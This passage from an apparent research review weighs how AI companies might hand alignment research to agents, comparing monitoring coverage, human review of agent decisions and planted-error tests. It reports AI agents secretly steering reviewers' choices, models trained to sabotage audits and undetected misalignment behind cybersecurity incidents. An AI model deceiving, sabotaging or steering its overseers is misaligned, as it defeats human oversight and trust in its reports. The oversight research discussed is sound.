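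*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week as potentially harmful, and that people read about 50 of them. At that rate, over a critical period of 26 to 52 weeks, the software would flag 2.6 to 5.2 million records and people would read 1,300 to 2,600 of them. These figures show that people see very little of what agents do, but they don't show how well Anthropic checks its research, because the reviewers look for harmful behaviour rather than weak experiments.

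A defender of the big claim could answer that better agents would also expand institutional capacity by building benchmarks and reviewing one another's work. Companies can also hire more reviewers. The scored tasks offer some support for this optimism, since Anthropic had an agent close most of an early production model's safety gap. But the agent relied on audits that people had already built, so the result also supports the paper's point about institutions.

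The argument also implies a limit on what better diagnosis can achieve. An agent's correct report that a deception test was too weak changes nothing if the company has no time to repeat the test before the release.

### Carlsmith's case for optimism

Carlsmith is more hopeful. His goal is AI that safely does all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. People could still supervise such a system and step in when they saw a problem, so it would not require the complete takeover in the plan's third stage.

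He distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process behind it. A reader could judge a textbook on string theory by working through its claims, or by asking who wrote it and whether other physicists had reviewed it. Most real judgements combine the two. For example, an employer's code review might catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that a programmer hid on purpose. The review can still be good enough if the employer has other reasons to think the programmer is honest.

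For the evaluation that found no deception, a researcher could check the output by reading the code, rerunning the test or trying it on a model trained to deceive. To check the process, the researcher could give the same agent 50 past evaluations whose flaws, if any, are already known, and count how many it diagnosed correctly. If it got 48 right, the researcher would have some reason to trust its diagnosis of the new evaluation, even if they couldn't check that diagnosis directly.

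This reasoning works only if the new case resembles the old ones. Carlsmith proposes testing how well skills carry over from easier tasks to harder ones. If people can judge physics problems at the first two difficulty levels but not the third, they can train an AI on the first level and test it on the second. Success would be some evidence that it can also manage the third. Bowkis and colleagues object that nobody can directly measure how well a skill carries over to tasks whose results people can't evaluate. For example, a diagnostician that recognises weak honesty tests might still fail to recognise a new kind of deception.

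Carlsmith also compares alignment with other fields. Work is easiest to evaluate when researchers are trying to improve a single number. Physics and biology often have no such number, but experiments and mathematics have helped scientists resolve many disagreements. Philosophers and people who try to predict the long-term future usually have neither, and their disagreements tend to last.

He thinks most empirical alignment research is like physics or biology, and in some ways easier, because researchers can examine a model's internals and run experiments at computer speed, often with less computing power than capabilities research needs. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to automate other sciences, so they will probably work hard on the general problem of evaluating research done by AI systems.

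Carlsmith finds this only partly reassuring, because solutions from biology might not arrive until AI has become much more powerful. Some alignment research is also closer to philosophy, including part of the work on a safety case, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement about risk.

Even in an ordinary experiment, someone has to ask whether it measures what the researchers think it does. When an agent suggests that a deception grader is counting evasive answers as lies, a person can usually check by reading some of the answers. If the agent reports that the grader has no such flaw, checking is much harder, because the agent may have failed to notice one. The agent's report is another null result, and its value depends on how good the agent is at finding flaws.

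Carlsmith and Bowkis et al. both think that agents can do a lot of empirical work, and both worry about research that experiments can't settle. They disagree mainly about whether the empirical work can improve evaluation methods before safety cases come to depend on agents' judgement. Carlsmith expects it to help a great deal. Bowkis et al. are less sure, partly because existing methods do not handle related evidence well. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue about a claim so that a person can judge one small part of it, but a person can judge such parts correctly without knowing how to combine ten results that may share a flaw.

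Both propose experiments that bear on this question. Researchers could choose a problem that specialists solved too recently for the AI system to have learned the solution in training, then test whether the system helps non-specialists reach the right answer. Success would support Carlsmith's view, but only for problems where at least some people can recognise the right answer.

### Handing over only tasks with automatic scores

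A cautious developer could let agents work only on tasks that a program can score. This option has the best experimental support, since agents beat the human comparison groups in both of Anthropic's studies, although neither comparison was on equal terms. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research. They also note that people have to choose benchmarks for each model and replace them as they become too easy, so the human work never completely ends.

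This division would leave out much of the research needed for a safety case. It might also narrow agents' work. Anthropic reports that 98 per cent of the methods its agents proposed for sycophancy used the same published technique. Refining known methods is useful, but it may not be enough for problems that require a new approach.

Success on scored tasks could also encourage developers to hand over the rest of alignment research too soon. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that early successes might leave little margin for error if automated research suddenly stopped working. A developer should therefore treat good benchmark results as weak evidence that the same agents can interpret an ambiguous audit.

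### Keeping people at decisions to drop or switch an approach

Another option is for agents to run the experiments while people decide when to abandon or change an approach. This is close to current practice. According to *rTaste* (2026), a risk assessment by METR found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. But Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. In this classification, an agent "leads" if it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve the result.

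Some evidence suggests that people improve these decisions. In the study by Lim and colleagues, a single human instruction to switch was enough to rescue stalled attempts. *rTaste* tests how well agents choose between experiments. It asks them to propose and rank five inexpensive experiments based on a recent paper. A separate system then attempts all five, which shows what the agent would have missed by following its own ranking. The agents were comparatively poor at judging their own proposals. Africa argues for a similar conclusion, and in March 2026 thought AI was unlikely to replace human judgement about research directions within 18 months.

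However, people may approve whatever the agent recommends. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which, 86 per cent of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. How much of this was due to the agent depends on how often people would have chosen that option anyway. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of systems that carry out research, points out that a record of approvals and rejections doesn't show whether the reviewer could distinguish good work from bad. Someone who approved 100 proposals after careful thought would leave the same record as someone who approved them without reading.

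There is also little evidence about what reviewers do in everyday work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on overseeing AI is conceptual or based on controlled studies with mostly artificial tasks.

Waiting for people also slows agents down. Pistillo and colleagues report that Claude sessions at Anthropic spend about 80 per cent of their time waiting for human input. An agent that works for three hours and then waits 12 hours overnight for an answer would be idle for that share of the time. By Amdahl's law, waiting takes up a larger share of the total time as the agent gets faster. A team can reduce the idle time by giving the agent other experiments that don't depend on the answer.

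### Requiring planted-error tests before delegation

A third option is to test the whole system of agents and reviewers on known errors before relying on it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI assistance. The results would show which kinds of error escape review. Carlsmith suggests a similar test for conceptual work, in which researchers write subtly bad philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people find the mistakes.

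Other safety-critical fields already test people on cases with known answers. Airport security staff in the United States see fictitious weapons on their X-ray screens during normal work, and clinical laboratories have to process samples for which only the regulator knows the correct results. Pistillo and colleagues propose similar tests for AI companies, including showing people flawed recommendations to see how often they override them. These tests would address the problem with approval records, because a reviewer who approved everything would fail.

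Apollo Research, where Pistillo and colleagues work, has run such tests on software that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor agents. No company has published a comparable test of the people who review what the software flags. This is a serious gap because those people are the last safeguard if the software misses something.

If reviewers catch all 59 of 59 planted errors, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that they miss fewer than 5 per cent of similar errors, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. If they miss one, the same conclusion requires 93 planted errors. Ten would be far too few, since reviewers who miss 20 per cent of errors would still have an 11 per cent chance of catching all ten.

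To compare how much human time the three options take, suppose that 20 agents run a total of 200 experiments a week. At the rate assumed earlier for the Arcadia runs, reading all the results would take 73 hours a week. The figures for the other options are rough guesses.

| Division of work | Assumption | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over only scored tasks | People check 50 examples and answers from each of ten possible benchmarks, at three minutes each | 25 hours per problem, repeated when models outgrow the benchmarks |
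| Keep people at decisions to drop or switch | Each agent reaches one such decision a week, and a person needs 30 minutes to make it | 10 hours a week |
| Require planted-error tests | People spend an hour writing, checking and reviewing each of 59 errors | 59 hours for each new model or type of task |

Having people keep making the decisions seems to take the least time for a short project, but after six weeks it has taken as much time as the planted-error tests. The 30 minutes may also be too little, because a person who has not followed the work might need several hours to decide whether six failed approaches justify giving up on a research question.

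A team could combine these options by handing over scored tasks first, then using planted errors to find the other tasks where agents diagnose failures well enough to work alone. People would then have more time for the decisions that agents handled badly in those tests. The tests would have to include null results caused by weak evaluations, not just bugs in code, because safety cases depend most on judging what a null result shows.

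Planted errors can give false reassurance if they are too easy to find. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, which tested its audits on models it had trained to sabotage the company openly. Later that year, Anthropic's audits gave no warning of the misalignment behind the cybersecurity incidents. An openly hostile model is probably easier to catch than one that pursues an ordinary task too recklessly. Mistakes that reviewers actually missed should make harder tests, and Anthropic's new hacking exercise is an example of a test built from a past failure.
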